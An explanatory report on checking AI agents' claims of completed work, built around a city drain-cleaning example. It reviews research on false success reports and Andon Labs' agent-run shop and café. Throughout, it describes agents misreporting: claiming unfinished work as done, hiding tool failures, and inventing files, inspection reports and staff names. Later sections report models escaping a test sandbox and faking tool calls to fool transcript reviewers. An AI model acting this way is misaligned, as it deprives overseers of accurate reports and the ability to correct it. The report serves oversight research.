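# Verifying what AI agents say they achieved in the physical world

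## What has to be checked when an agent reports on its own work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents now act on the physical world by buying things, steering machines or hiring people. The agent that arranged a job often also reports how it went. The overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to believe the report and act on it, may have no easy way to check it. The same problem arose before AI, when carmakers ran emissions tests on their own cars, factories hired the auditors who measured their smoke, and developers of carbon projects estimated the savings they went on to sell.

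Suppose a city gives an AI agent a budget and a list of 2,000 street drains to have cleaned before the rainy season. The agent finds contractors, books crews, collects their photographs and pays their invoices. After six weeks it reports 1,960 drains done and 40 out of reach under parked cars. The drainage department now has to decide how far to trust the figure of 1,960, which depends first on what "done" means.

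### Action, state and effect

When an agent reports that work on a street drain is "done", it might mean that a crew came and worked on the drain (an action claim), that the drain is now clear (a state claim), or that the street will flood less than it would have without the work (an effect claim). Any of these can be true while the others are false.

These claims also need different evidence. Work orders, vehicle location traces and weighbridge tickets for the debris help show whether a crew came. To check the state of the drain, somebody has to lift the grate or put a camera down the pipe. A claim about the work's effect needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the work, perhaps from similar streets that the crews left alone.

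Between August 2017 and June 2018, contractors in New Orleans inspected 26,000 catch basins (the chambers under the kerbside grates), cleaned more than 15,400 and repaired another 3,400, the local station WWL-TV reported. They billed about $16.5 million. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General (2019) audited the project and concluded that the contractors had performed the services in their contract. The audit supported the claim that the work was done but left open its effect on flooding. The auditors warned that the pipes underneath might be clogged or broken, in which case water would not drain properly even through a clean basin.

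State claims can fail more simply. Big Easy Magazine's *Catch Basins Marked Cleaned Found Full of Dirt and Debris* (2019) describes a resident who opened the four catch basins on his block in July 2019, as a tropical storm approached. The city's website listed them as "cleaned/inspected", but they were full of compacted mud, leaves and roots. This is one household's account of four basins in a city with more than 65,000, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. The label could still have been true, because "cleaned/inspected" also covers a basin that a crew looked into but didn't clean.

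A state claim can also be true when the action claim is false. As of August 2026, SWBNO's *Storm Drain Cleaning*, a public dashboard from the New Orleans water board, listed 1,272 basins cleaned by contractors that year, with a footnote that the count includes basins already assessed as clean. For those basins, the state claim is true but the action claim may well be false. This matters a good deal to whoever pays by the basin, though hardly at all to someone worried about flooding. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for supervising agents that operate software through its screens, requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that it cannot take credit for something that was already so. For a drain, that would mean photographs from before and after the work. The design also has an independent verifier confirm that nothing changed that should have stayed the same. A drainage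 department would want that check too, since a crew can clear one drain by shovelling the silt into the next.

### Why a drain is harder to check than a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes a software example in which an airline's AI agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success, and a single database query is enough to expose it. *StateAct* (2026) makes this kind of check part of the agent's routine by having a separate checker open the saved file or the application's own data store when the agent says it has finished. The checker has the task instruction and access to the machine, but it never sees the agent's account of what it did. It also rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

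The city's database of drains can't provide an equivalent check, because its entries come from the agent's report and a query would only return the same claim. Records that people keep by hand are not obviously better. Auditors who visited a sample of rain gardens (planted beds that soak up street water) found that many had incomplete and inaccurate maintenance logs, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Audit Finds Mismanagement and Shoddy Oversight of City-Owned Rain Gardens*.

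Somebody therefore has to inspect the work on site, which costs money, especially underground. Daily Kesari reported that in June 2026 the Indian city of Pune decided to send robots to inspect its drain cleaning, after repeated allegations that contractors had been paid for work they had not done. Within a week, Pudhari News' *Pune Drain Cleaning Scam* (2026) reported that camera inspections in about 700 storm-water lines had found silt and rubbish in many of them, which photographs taken from the street could not have shown. According to the report, half of the cleaning work was in question.

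The evidence also decays. One storm can fill a clean drain with leaves, so an inspector who arrives three weeks late may be unable to tell whether the crew skipped the drain or it filled up again. Loose leaves prove very little, but occasionally the debris shows how long it has been there. The roots running through the mud in New Orleans had taken more than a fortnight to grow.

Sensors also capture only part of a scene. A photograph of a clean grate doesn't show the pipe, and may not show the street name. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' judgement under this kind of restriction. The agents move through a simulated house with only a first-person camera view and receive no signal that an action has worked. They must end with a report, which software compares with the hidden state of the simulation. Some models reached the goal but never reported it, and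 others reported a success that the hidden state contradicted. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlling robots had contact feedback as well as images, but still claimed success on some attempts that an independent verifier had marked as failures. The drain agent is in a worse position than either group, because it receives only what the crews choose to send.

Better cameras do not help the city verify the effect of cleaning drains. After a storm, the city can see whether a street with clean drains flooded, but not whether the same storm would have flooded it if the drains had been left alone. In a mild season, the streets stay dry whatever the crews did.

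There is also a chain of people between the agent and the drain, because the agent hires a contractor, who hires a crew. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that whoever delegates should verify the work of the agent directly below and use a signed attestation passed up the chain to check that this agent properly verified its own subcontractor. This helps establish who is responsible for what. A signature shows who vouched for the drain, but the drain may still be full of silt, so someone at the bottom of the chain has to have looked at it.

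Asking that person for more proof may reassure an overseer, but it also burdens the person and can subject them to surveillance. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines the evidence of completion required by listings on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. The proof can be just a written acknowledgement, or it can include the worker's location and repeated monitoring. Listings that the site's metadata tied to an agent or bot were more likely than those labelled "human" to ask for at least one of location proof, recurring monitoring or action in the physical world.

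### Where a false report comes from

Suppose drain 614 is among the 1,960 on the list but is full of silt. Its entry is then a false success report, because it reports a task as complete when the state of the world shows that it isn't. How did the drain get onto the list?

Honest error is one possibility. The crew cleaned number 641, or the agent matched a good photograph to the wrong address.

Another possibility is that nobody checked the drains. The agent received an invoice for the whole street and marked every drain on it as done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that review files, and reports it in about half of the reviews that the agents left incomplete. The paper counts an agent as overclaiming when its final answer asserts something that its own record of actions contradicts,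 such as having read a file it never opened. This definition is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

The crew may also have done well only on what the city measures. If the city accepts a photograph taken through the grate, a crew can scoop out only the top layer of debris and submit a genuine photograph of a drain that is still blocked.

Finally, someone may have tampered with the measurement. The Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Indian city of Gurugram dismissed two contract sanitation workers who had used false GPS positions and AI-generated pictures of clean streets to skip work.

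All of these produce the same line in the spreadsheet. Telling them apart is hard even in a simulator, and Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to infer an internal cause from a failed episode. The checker mostly does not need to know the cause for the decision at hand, because in every case an inspector who lifts the grate of drain 614 finds silt and the figure of 1,960 is wrong.

The cause matters more when deciding how to fix the problem, since a muddled address list and a dishonest contractor call for different responses. It also affects which check to use. Errors and unsupported claims tend to leave traces that a clerk can find at a desk, such as an invoice with no photograph, because nobody was hiding anything. Rereading the same measurement won't detect gaming or tampering, so a checker who cannot rule them out needs another way to check the outcome, which generally means paying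 for visits.

### How many drains to open

The usual form of such a visit is a back-check, in which someone independent of the first measurer measures a sample of the cases again. How large should the sample be? Let f be the share of the 1,960 claims that are false. A drain picked at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n drains picked at random all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. So

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f)^n

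| False share f | False claims among 1,960 | Visits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 392 | 14 |
| 5% | 98 | 59 |
| 1% | about 20 | 299 |

A handy approximation is 3 divided by f. The size of the job barely enters, so 59 visits do about as much for a city with 200,000 drains as for one with 2,000. (For small jobs the formula is slightly pessimistic, because an inspector never draws the same drain twice. On a list of 1,960 about 270 visits would do in place of the 299.)

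If all 59 drains pass, the city can conclude that a false share of 5% or more is unlikely, but some of the other 1,901 drains could still be blocked. If only one drain were bad, the city would have to open 1,862 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The inspection also has to be good enough to recognise a false claim. An inspector who only looks through the grate and misses half of the silted drains is half as likely to find a false claim on each visit, and so needs 119 visits instead of 59.

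Inspections work as a check only if whoever reports the work can't predict the visits. If the crews know which 59 drains the inspector will open, they can clean those, and all 59 will pass even if half of the list is false. Parab-Pandit (2026), in *Mumbai*, reports an allegation by a politician from the Maharashtra Navnirman Sena party that drain contractors hear in advance about visits by ruling-party leaders and clean up for them. He is a political rival and the city defends its monitoring, so this remains only an allegation. An AI agent could learn about inspections without a tip-off, because an agent that books the crews may also have access to the calendar in which the department books its inspectors.

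### When misreporting pays

Visits can also discourage false reports, if a discovery costs the reporter enough. The standard treatment is by the economist Gary Becker, in an essay of 1968. A person commits an offence, argues Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For a reporter who is indifferent to risk this comes down to an inequality. Misreporting pays when

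gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a contractor saves $40 by skipping a drain. If the city spreads 59 visits over 1,960 drains, each drain has a 3% chance of a visit, so the fine for each false claim found has to exceed about $1,330 to make skipping unprofitable on average. The city could instead impose one flat penalty if it finds any false claim. A contractor who skips 98 drains saves $3,920 and has a 95% chance of being caught, so a penalty a little over $4,120 is enough. But that penalty wouldn't deter a contractor who saves $40,000 by skipping 1,000 drains. The penalty has to grow with the size of the job, as it would if the city withheld payment for the whole contract.

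Rare inspections backed by enormous fines seem to deter less in practice than in theory. Becker points out that for risk-neutral offenders, cutting the chance of detection and raising the punishment in proportion leaves deterrence unchanged and saves on enforcement, which might appeal to a city with few inspectors. But he also cites evidence that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

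In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, one party sees the outcome, the other has to pay to see it, and their contract sets in advance which reports will be checked. In the lending case, the lender investigates when a borrower reports a bad result, because a borrower gains by claiming to have less money. The drain agent and its contractors gain by reporting success, so the inspector should spend time on the 1,960 reports of success rather than the other 40.

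The contractors weigh gains against fines, but an AI agent pays no fine. The loss falls on its operator, the company or person who deployed it, and reaches the agent only if the operator retrains, re-instructs or replaces it. Penalties do not reduce honest error either, except that they may persuade the operator to pay for better checking. The sampling formula does not depend on any of these assumptions about motive, which is a reason to rely on it more than on the inequality.

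### Five questions for any check

Mumbai requires photographs, video and CCTV footage of its drain cleaning and analyses them with an AI-based system. By 13 June 2026 it had fined contractors more than Rs 9.25 crore (92.5 million rupees), which it was recovering from their bills, according to Mid-Day's *Mumbai* (2026). That sounds like a check that works. Yet the official in charge of projects named failure to verify sites and upload videos among the key reasons for the penalties, as Parab-Pandit reports, and on the same day the Maharashtra Navnirman Sena released photographs of drains that it said were still choked with silt. A contractor can lose money there for a missing video, and it is less clear what happens to one with a complete set of videos and a dirty drain. Whether a check deserves trust depends on the answers to five questions:

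1. Who measured? Footage that a contractor uploads is the contractor's measurement, even when the city's software reads it.
2. Who chose the measurer, and who paid? An inspector who needs the contractor's goodwill for the next job has a reason to see a clean drain.
3. Could the reporter foresee the check? A standing demand for video is entirely foreseeable. A visit is foreseeable if someone makes a phone call first.
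4. Did anyone measure the outcome itself? Here that means silt in the pipe, or water on the road, as opposed to a form or a film of people working.
5. What happened after a discrepancy? A deduction from the bill punishes the contractor, but somebody still has to go back and clear the drain before the rain comes.

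## False success reports by AI agents where the truth is known

Researchers can count an agent's false reports when they have a reliable record of what happened, such as a simulator's memory, a test database or a complete log of the agent's actions. Five studies from between December 2025 and November 2026 do this for digital work (simulated housekeeping, customer service, office files and programming). None included an in-person inspection of a physical object, so their percentages don't transfer to work on a city's drains. Some of the same mistakes may occur there, partly because an agent that manages crews spends most of its time on digital tasks such as reading invoices and photographs.

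### Reports checked against the state of the world

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues put 20 models through VIGIL, their camera-only test in a simulated house. Its 1,000 fixed episodes cover eight kinds of task, from walking up to a visible object to moving an obstacle and using whatever it blocked. Each episode gets two scores:

- W (world completed) is 1 if the goal holds in the simulator's hidden state when the episode ends.
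- B (benchmark success) is 1 only if the goal holds, the agent's last action was to report, and the report matches the hidden state.

An agent that switches on the right lamp and then wanders until it runs out of steps scores 1 on W and 0 on B. The model InternVL3.5-38B often failed in this way. It reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them. Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, reached the goal about as often (40.4% of episodes, compared with 39.9% for InternVL3.5-38B) but scored 37.1% on B, compared with 17.4%.

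If an agent clears a drain but doesn't report it, the overseer loses little more than the time spent on an unnecessary visit. False reports of success are the bigger worry. The difference between W and B doesn't measure them, because an agent that never reached the goal scores zero on both, whatever it reports.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | Ended in a false report |
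|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, W and B differ by only four points, but the model made more than three false reports for every verified success.

The simulator also tracks progress step by step, so Chen and colleagues could check how far an agent had got when it falsely reported success. Across the ten models they analysed in detail, 65–88% of the false success reports came at exactly zero progress, when the agent had moved no closer to its target and changed nothing relevant. Few or none came from agents more than three-quarters of the way to the goal. If the same pattern held for drains, most false reports would concern drains that no crew had visited, and vehicle traces would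 expose them without anyone lifting a grate. It is far from certain that the pattern would hold, since the drain agent's false reports can also start with a crew.

Some of the tasks only ask the agent to look at an object and report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 met the world condition in 92.8% of these episodes but gave the correct report in only 72.0%.

Telling the agent more about its own movements helped some models and not others. Chen and colleagues added two signals similar to what a physical robot might sense, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro's B score rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its B score rose by less than one point, and it more often ended without any report.

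The results come from one simulator and one set of rules, and Chen and colleagues have not shown that they hold for physical robots. They warn that requiring a report may bring out failures that would stay hidden if the agent could simply stop. Several of the models are also old by now.

Advani's June 2026 study examined a different kind of hidden state, typified by a missing airline refund. It used 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a public test in which agents from eight model families serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program compared each run's final state with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani automatically labelled the failures by the agent's closing message, counting phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" as claims of success and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as honest failure. When he read 200 of them by hand, he agreed with the labels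 91.5% of the time. There were 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

GPT-5.2 presented 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking presented 79%. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before answering, but in that reasoning it tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Labels that depend on wording are open to doubt, so Advani repeated the exercise on AppWorld. In this test, agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agents wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. However, this figure excludes two agent designs that write "success" every time they finish and 3,120 runs that ended without any entry. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder)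 are also several generations old.

The figure is also a share of failures, but an overseer needs to know what share of success reports are false. Advani's tau2-bench counts allow a rough estimate. If the agents also reported success in all 8,146 runs that really succeeded, then 616 of their 8,762 success reports were false, or about 7%. By the sampling formula for back-checks, 42 random checks would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The share would probably be higher on harder jobs, because agents would really succeed less often.

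### When a second party can look

In the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom part, where customers want help with their devices, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the first two parts (Advani's introduction gives the range as 44–52%) and 3% in telecom. On the same assumption as before, roughly 12% of success reports were false in the first two parts and roughly 0.4% in telecom.

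Advani treats the idea that agents report honestly when someone else can check the result as a hypothesis, because only one of his domains, telecom, has a second party, and it had only 15 false successes. Telecom also differs from the other two domains in many other ways. Agents succeeded in 89% of telecom runs against 78% elsewhere, so the remaining failures may be of a different kind. His phrase list might also suit refunds better than device repairs, although the share of unclear messages was no higher in telecom, which counts against that explanation. Isolating the cause would require running the same tasks twice and changing only whether the customer can check the result.

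If the second party does make the difference, it could do so in at least two ways. A customer who replies that the phone still has no signal gives the agent information it lacked, so the agent can correct an honest error before closing the conversation. A customer who hasn't checked yet but might would affect only an agent that adjusts its claims to the chance of being caught. For the drains, the first mechanism would call for letting residents answer the agent directly ("the drain outside number 12 is still full"), and the second for unannounced inspections. Both seem worth having, but the telecom result doesn't show which one works.

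### Reports checked against the agent's own record

A log of everything the agent opened, ran and sent can expose many false reports without anyone checking the outcome. OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues, September 2026) uses this approach. It gave agents folders of documents or code to review in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a sprint-planning brief, and ran each of 12 models up to 100 times. The files always fitted into the model's working memory, so nothing prevented a full review. The benchmark leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had been shown to the agent or one of its helpers.

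In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete reviews,

- 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete,
- 27.5% left the gap unmentioned, and
- 19.6% admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these made up 59% of incomplete reviews for the best model, Claude Opus 5, and 96% for the worst, GPT-5.6-luna. In total, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review, more than the 366 that had touched every file.

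Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the folders. When agents skipped files but claimed their review was complete, they missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% when they touched every file. When agents admitted a gap, they missed 77%, but their readers knew to look again.

These rates come from deliberately demanding scenarios, because smaller collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the claims in the final reports, but the count of unread files comes directly from the log.

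People have also encountered false success reports outside the laboratory. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a case from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This anecdote is second-hand, but it closely matches what Smyth and colleagues measured.

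This is probably the digital finding that carries over best to physical work. The drain agent has to review 1,960 sets of photographs before it marks the drains as done. If it opens only 300 and reports that it reviewed them all, its log will show the gap, just as it would if the agent had skipped files in a folder of code.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with the records of the work that preceded them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and their agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). These claims include wrong counts and unfounded technical explanations as well as false reports of success. The figure applies only to this sample, which came from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs,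 and it excludes claims that the surviving records couldn't settle.

Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The agents had seldom invented all of the work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong branch of the project and reported "Done". Another sent out a repair and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the older version, and the new version had not started. Similarly, a street crew might thoroughly clean the wrong drain or submit a good photograph from last month.

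Such cases came to light only after users noticed something wrong, and each took an average of 4.3 more user messages to sort out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about various failures when delegating work, including agents misrepresenting what they did. Users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. These are opinions, and nobody tested whether users would have missed the failures, but they are a reason not to assume that few complaints mean few failures.

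### AI judges and confident wording

To avoid reading thousands of logs, operators often ask a second AI model to judge whether the first one finished the job. Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions, and measured them by the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random true one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, did not help. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of commands, the best score was 0.54.

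On tau2-bench, judges rated runs as more complete when the closing message used confident language, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded. They were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, long and complicated command sequences had a similar effect.

A simple statistical classifier did better than the judges. It counts words and short phrases and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. When Advani let each method flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its performance fell sharply when he trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or vice versa. In a preliminary test,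 rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also flipped roughly 20–25% of the verdicts, for classifiers and judges alike.

Newer judges with a narrower task look much more capable. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares them with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when it was given the same log but only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Advani's judges were older models answering a different question, so this result doesn't refute Advani's. But it suggests that an operator should ask a judge whether the log supports each claim, rather than whether the job looks finished.

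Such a detector checks whether the report agrees with the log. For a programming task, the log records much of the outcome because the agent runs the tests itself. For drain 614, the log contains only the contractor's paperwork, so the detector could replace the clerk's desk check but not the inspector's visit.

### When the task cannot be done

Smyth and colleagues gave agents work that was tedious but possible, whereas Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, deliberately broke something in each task. Their 200 tasks, 40 for each of five kinds of obstacle, ask the agent to read, find or download a document in a field such as medicine or economics. An honest agent would report the obstacle. The averages for 11 models were as follows.

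| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Silently used the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
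| | Invented the file | 22.3% |
| The file to download does not exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% |
| | Invented the file | 45.0% |

Some agents invented a whole medical record or policy report, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and then analysed it as if they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic, so GPT-5, which often wrote a substitute but labelled it, scored zero on both measures for the non-existent file. A checker who only confirmed that the file existed would have passed the invented files, and a generated photograph could mislead a checker of physical work in the same way.

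Ordinary features of the instructions made concealment more likely. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, and removing that requirement reduced the share of unreported failures by 22 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. Similarly, if the drain agent's form accepts only "done" or "out of reach", the agent can't report "the contractor sent nothing and I don't know". Explicitly telling the agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal also helped, reducing concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%.

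Guo and colleagues obstructed every task, so their figures measure how agents behave when stuck, not how often they get stuck. A street-cleaning agent would meet obstacles constantly, though, such as contractors who don't reply, cars that block the grates and photographs that fail to upload. GPT-5 judged all the models, including itself, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What the developers disclose

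AI companies describe each major model's abilities and risks in a published document called a system card. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents to which it gives parts of a job) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

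The warning about subagents fits what Smyth and colleagues found when they required six models to delegate. The agents covered more files, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the still-incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap. An agent that hires contractors is in a similar position, except that it can't read a contractor's log.

Companies also disclose individual incidents. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. These were the first reports under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. The reports show what can happen, but they cannot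 be used to estimate how often it does, because OpenAI assessed its own models and chose which six cases to publish.

OpenAI has tried to train the behaviour away. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may still have helped, since nobody tested the same models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be easier to learn than admitting to having skipped the last 40 files.

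### Whether to call it deception

Guo and colleagues use the word "deception" but define it without any reference to motive. Let g be the user's goal, R the agent's final report and τ the full record of what it did. The function Φ gives 1 if the task looks successful on a given body of evidence and 0 if it doesn't. An agent deceives when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

which means that the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. By this definition an honest mix-up counts as deception too, and Guo and colleagues say that they do not mean a maliciously learned policy. Yet their discussion of cases goes further and speaks of "deliberate concealment". They point to logs in which the agent's own search had printed "Dose found: None" before the agent gave the user a definite dose.

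The other studies use more neutral terms. Smyth and colleagues call the behavior overclaiming and offer two explanations, both involving training that failed to separate doing the work from reporting it done. Graders may have been unable to tell the difference and rewarded convincing summaries, or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported and never learned which of the two mattered. Advani suggests that false success can be seen as a kind of hallucination about task completion. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their zero-progress reports come from agents that misjudge the room or that use the report as a way out of the task.

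Nolan reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Fortune that recent models show "an increased propensity to cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal". Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, gave Nolan a more mundane explanation. He said human graders first taught models that long answers look thorough, and developers then pushed for brevity to save money, until the models did less than users had asked without saying so. Bengio also mentions the pressure to save computing costs, so the two accounts partly overlap. Explaining how the habit arose doesn't settle whether the models misreport knowingly.

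Evidence that the agent had the contrary information and used it would help to settle whether a false report was concealment or a mistake. An agent that misreads a lamp through a poor camera view lacks that information. An agent that skipped files had it in its log, but may have failed to check a long log. The effect of instructions is stronger evidence. Asking agents to report anything abnormal cut concealment by a third or more, which should not have happened if they had simply failed to notice broken tools. But the request might also have made them look harder, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

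The clearest case for calling some false reports deliberate comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents expecting someone to inspect their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are hard to describe as hallucinations or as forgetting to count. Such fakery also undermines an overseer's easiest check, comparing the agent's report with its log, because the two can agree perfectly when the agent has falsified both.

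## AI agents that run a shop and a café and hire people

Anyone checking an agent's report about a real shop has to rely on receipts, deliveries and the people on site, because there is no hidden state to compare the report with. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened two such businesses in April 2026. The agent Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and the agent Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Journalists have visited both often enough that it is usually possible to work out who caught a mistake and how.

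### How the agents act on the world

Both businesses grew out of vending machines. Andon Labs was Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, which put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that the machines had taken in more than $14,000 in total, but that no agent had made a meaningful profit. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people filled the machines and approved each final purchase.

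Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave its agent Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna watches the premises through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone. It told Sherwood News that it also uses Stripe for payments, Square for the sales kiosk and Gusto for staff administration. To buy something, a customer picks up a telephone receiver and talks to Luna, which processes the sale. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting visitors and restocking the shelves.

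Mona runs on Google's Gemini model and started with about $21,000. It sends the baristas instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Landymore (2026) writes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona advertised for staff on LinkedIn, arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Neither agent can pick anything up, and cameras only partly make up for that. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it, the clerk told IEEE Spectrum (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). He could correct Luna because he was in the room. He also has some freedom to do so because Andon Labs itself employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

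### The false statements, and who caught them

Luna indicated that the shop sold tea, but it does not, according to RetailWire, which took the story from NBC News. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also falsely claimed to have signed the lease and ordered products. Journalists had published these stories by 11 April, less than two weeks after the shop opened. The tea and lease claims were simple to check, because anyone can look for tea on the shelves and the signature on the lease belongs to Andon Labs. The lease claim combined a true state claim (the shop had a signed lease) with a false action claim (Luna had signed it).

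Mona's application for outdoor seating included a sketch of the street, which the agent had never seen. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the police returned the application for revision. The police had to approve the seating anyway, so this check required nothing extra from Andon Labs, though it took some police time.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that an agent in an earlier vending experiment promised refunds it never issued. Checking the records is enough to expose this, as with the airline refund in Advani's study.

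The safety report on the vending machines gives three more cases, with the conversations attached. In the first, Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in, filled a shopping cart and stopped at the last page so that a person could click the button. It had no such script. When Backlund told it this in the same conversation, the agent gave the script's supposed name and listed its inputs. When he threatened to shut the system down, it offered to stop using the script but still did not admit that the script didn't exist.

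The second case began when the other co-founder, Lukas Petersson, asked who made sure prices were fair. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, described a pricing team and gave four names when he asked for them. In its reasoning log, the agent noted that it had no actual names and made some up.

The third is the closest to a false report about physical work. Petersson asked an agent running on the same small model for the latest monthly safety inspection of a vending machine. No such document existed. The agent replied with a link, an inspection date of 31 July 2025 and a list of findings, which included sound wiring, no fire hazards and "Minor wear on cabinet hinges fixed". It added that it had emailed him the file, although it had noted in its reasoning that it couldn't send email. The worn hinges make the summary convincing, because a real inspection tends to turn up small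 faults that someone has already repaired. A reader could have tried the link. But if the agent had been able to create a file, as the agents in Guo and colleagues' study did, only someone who knew that no inspector had come would have had an obvious reason to doubt it.

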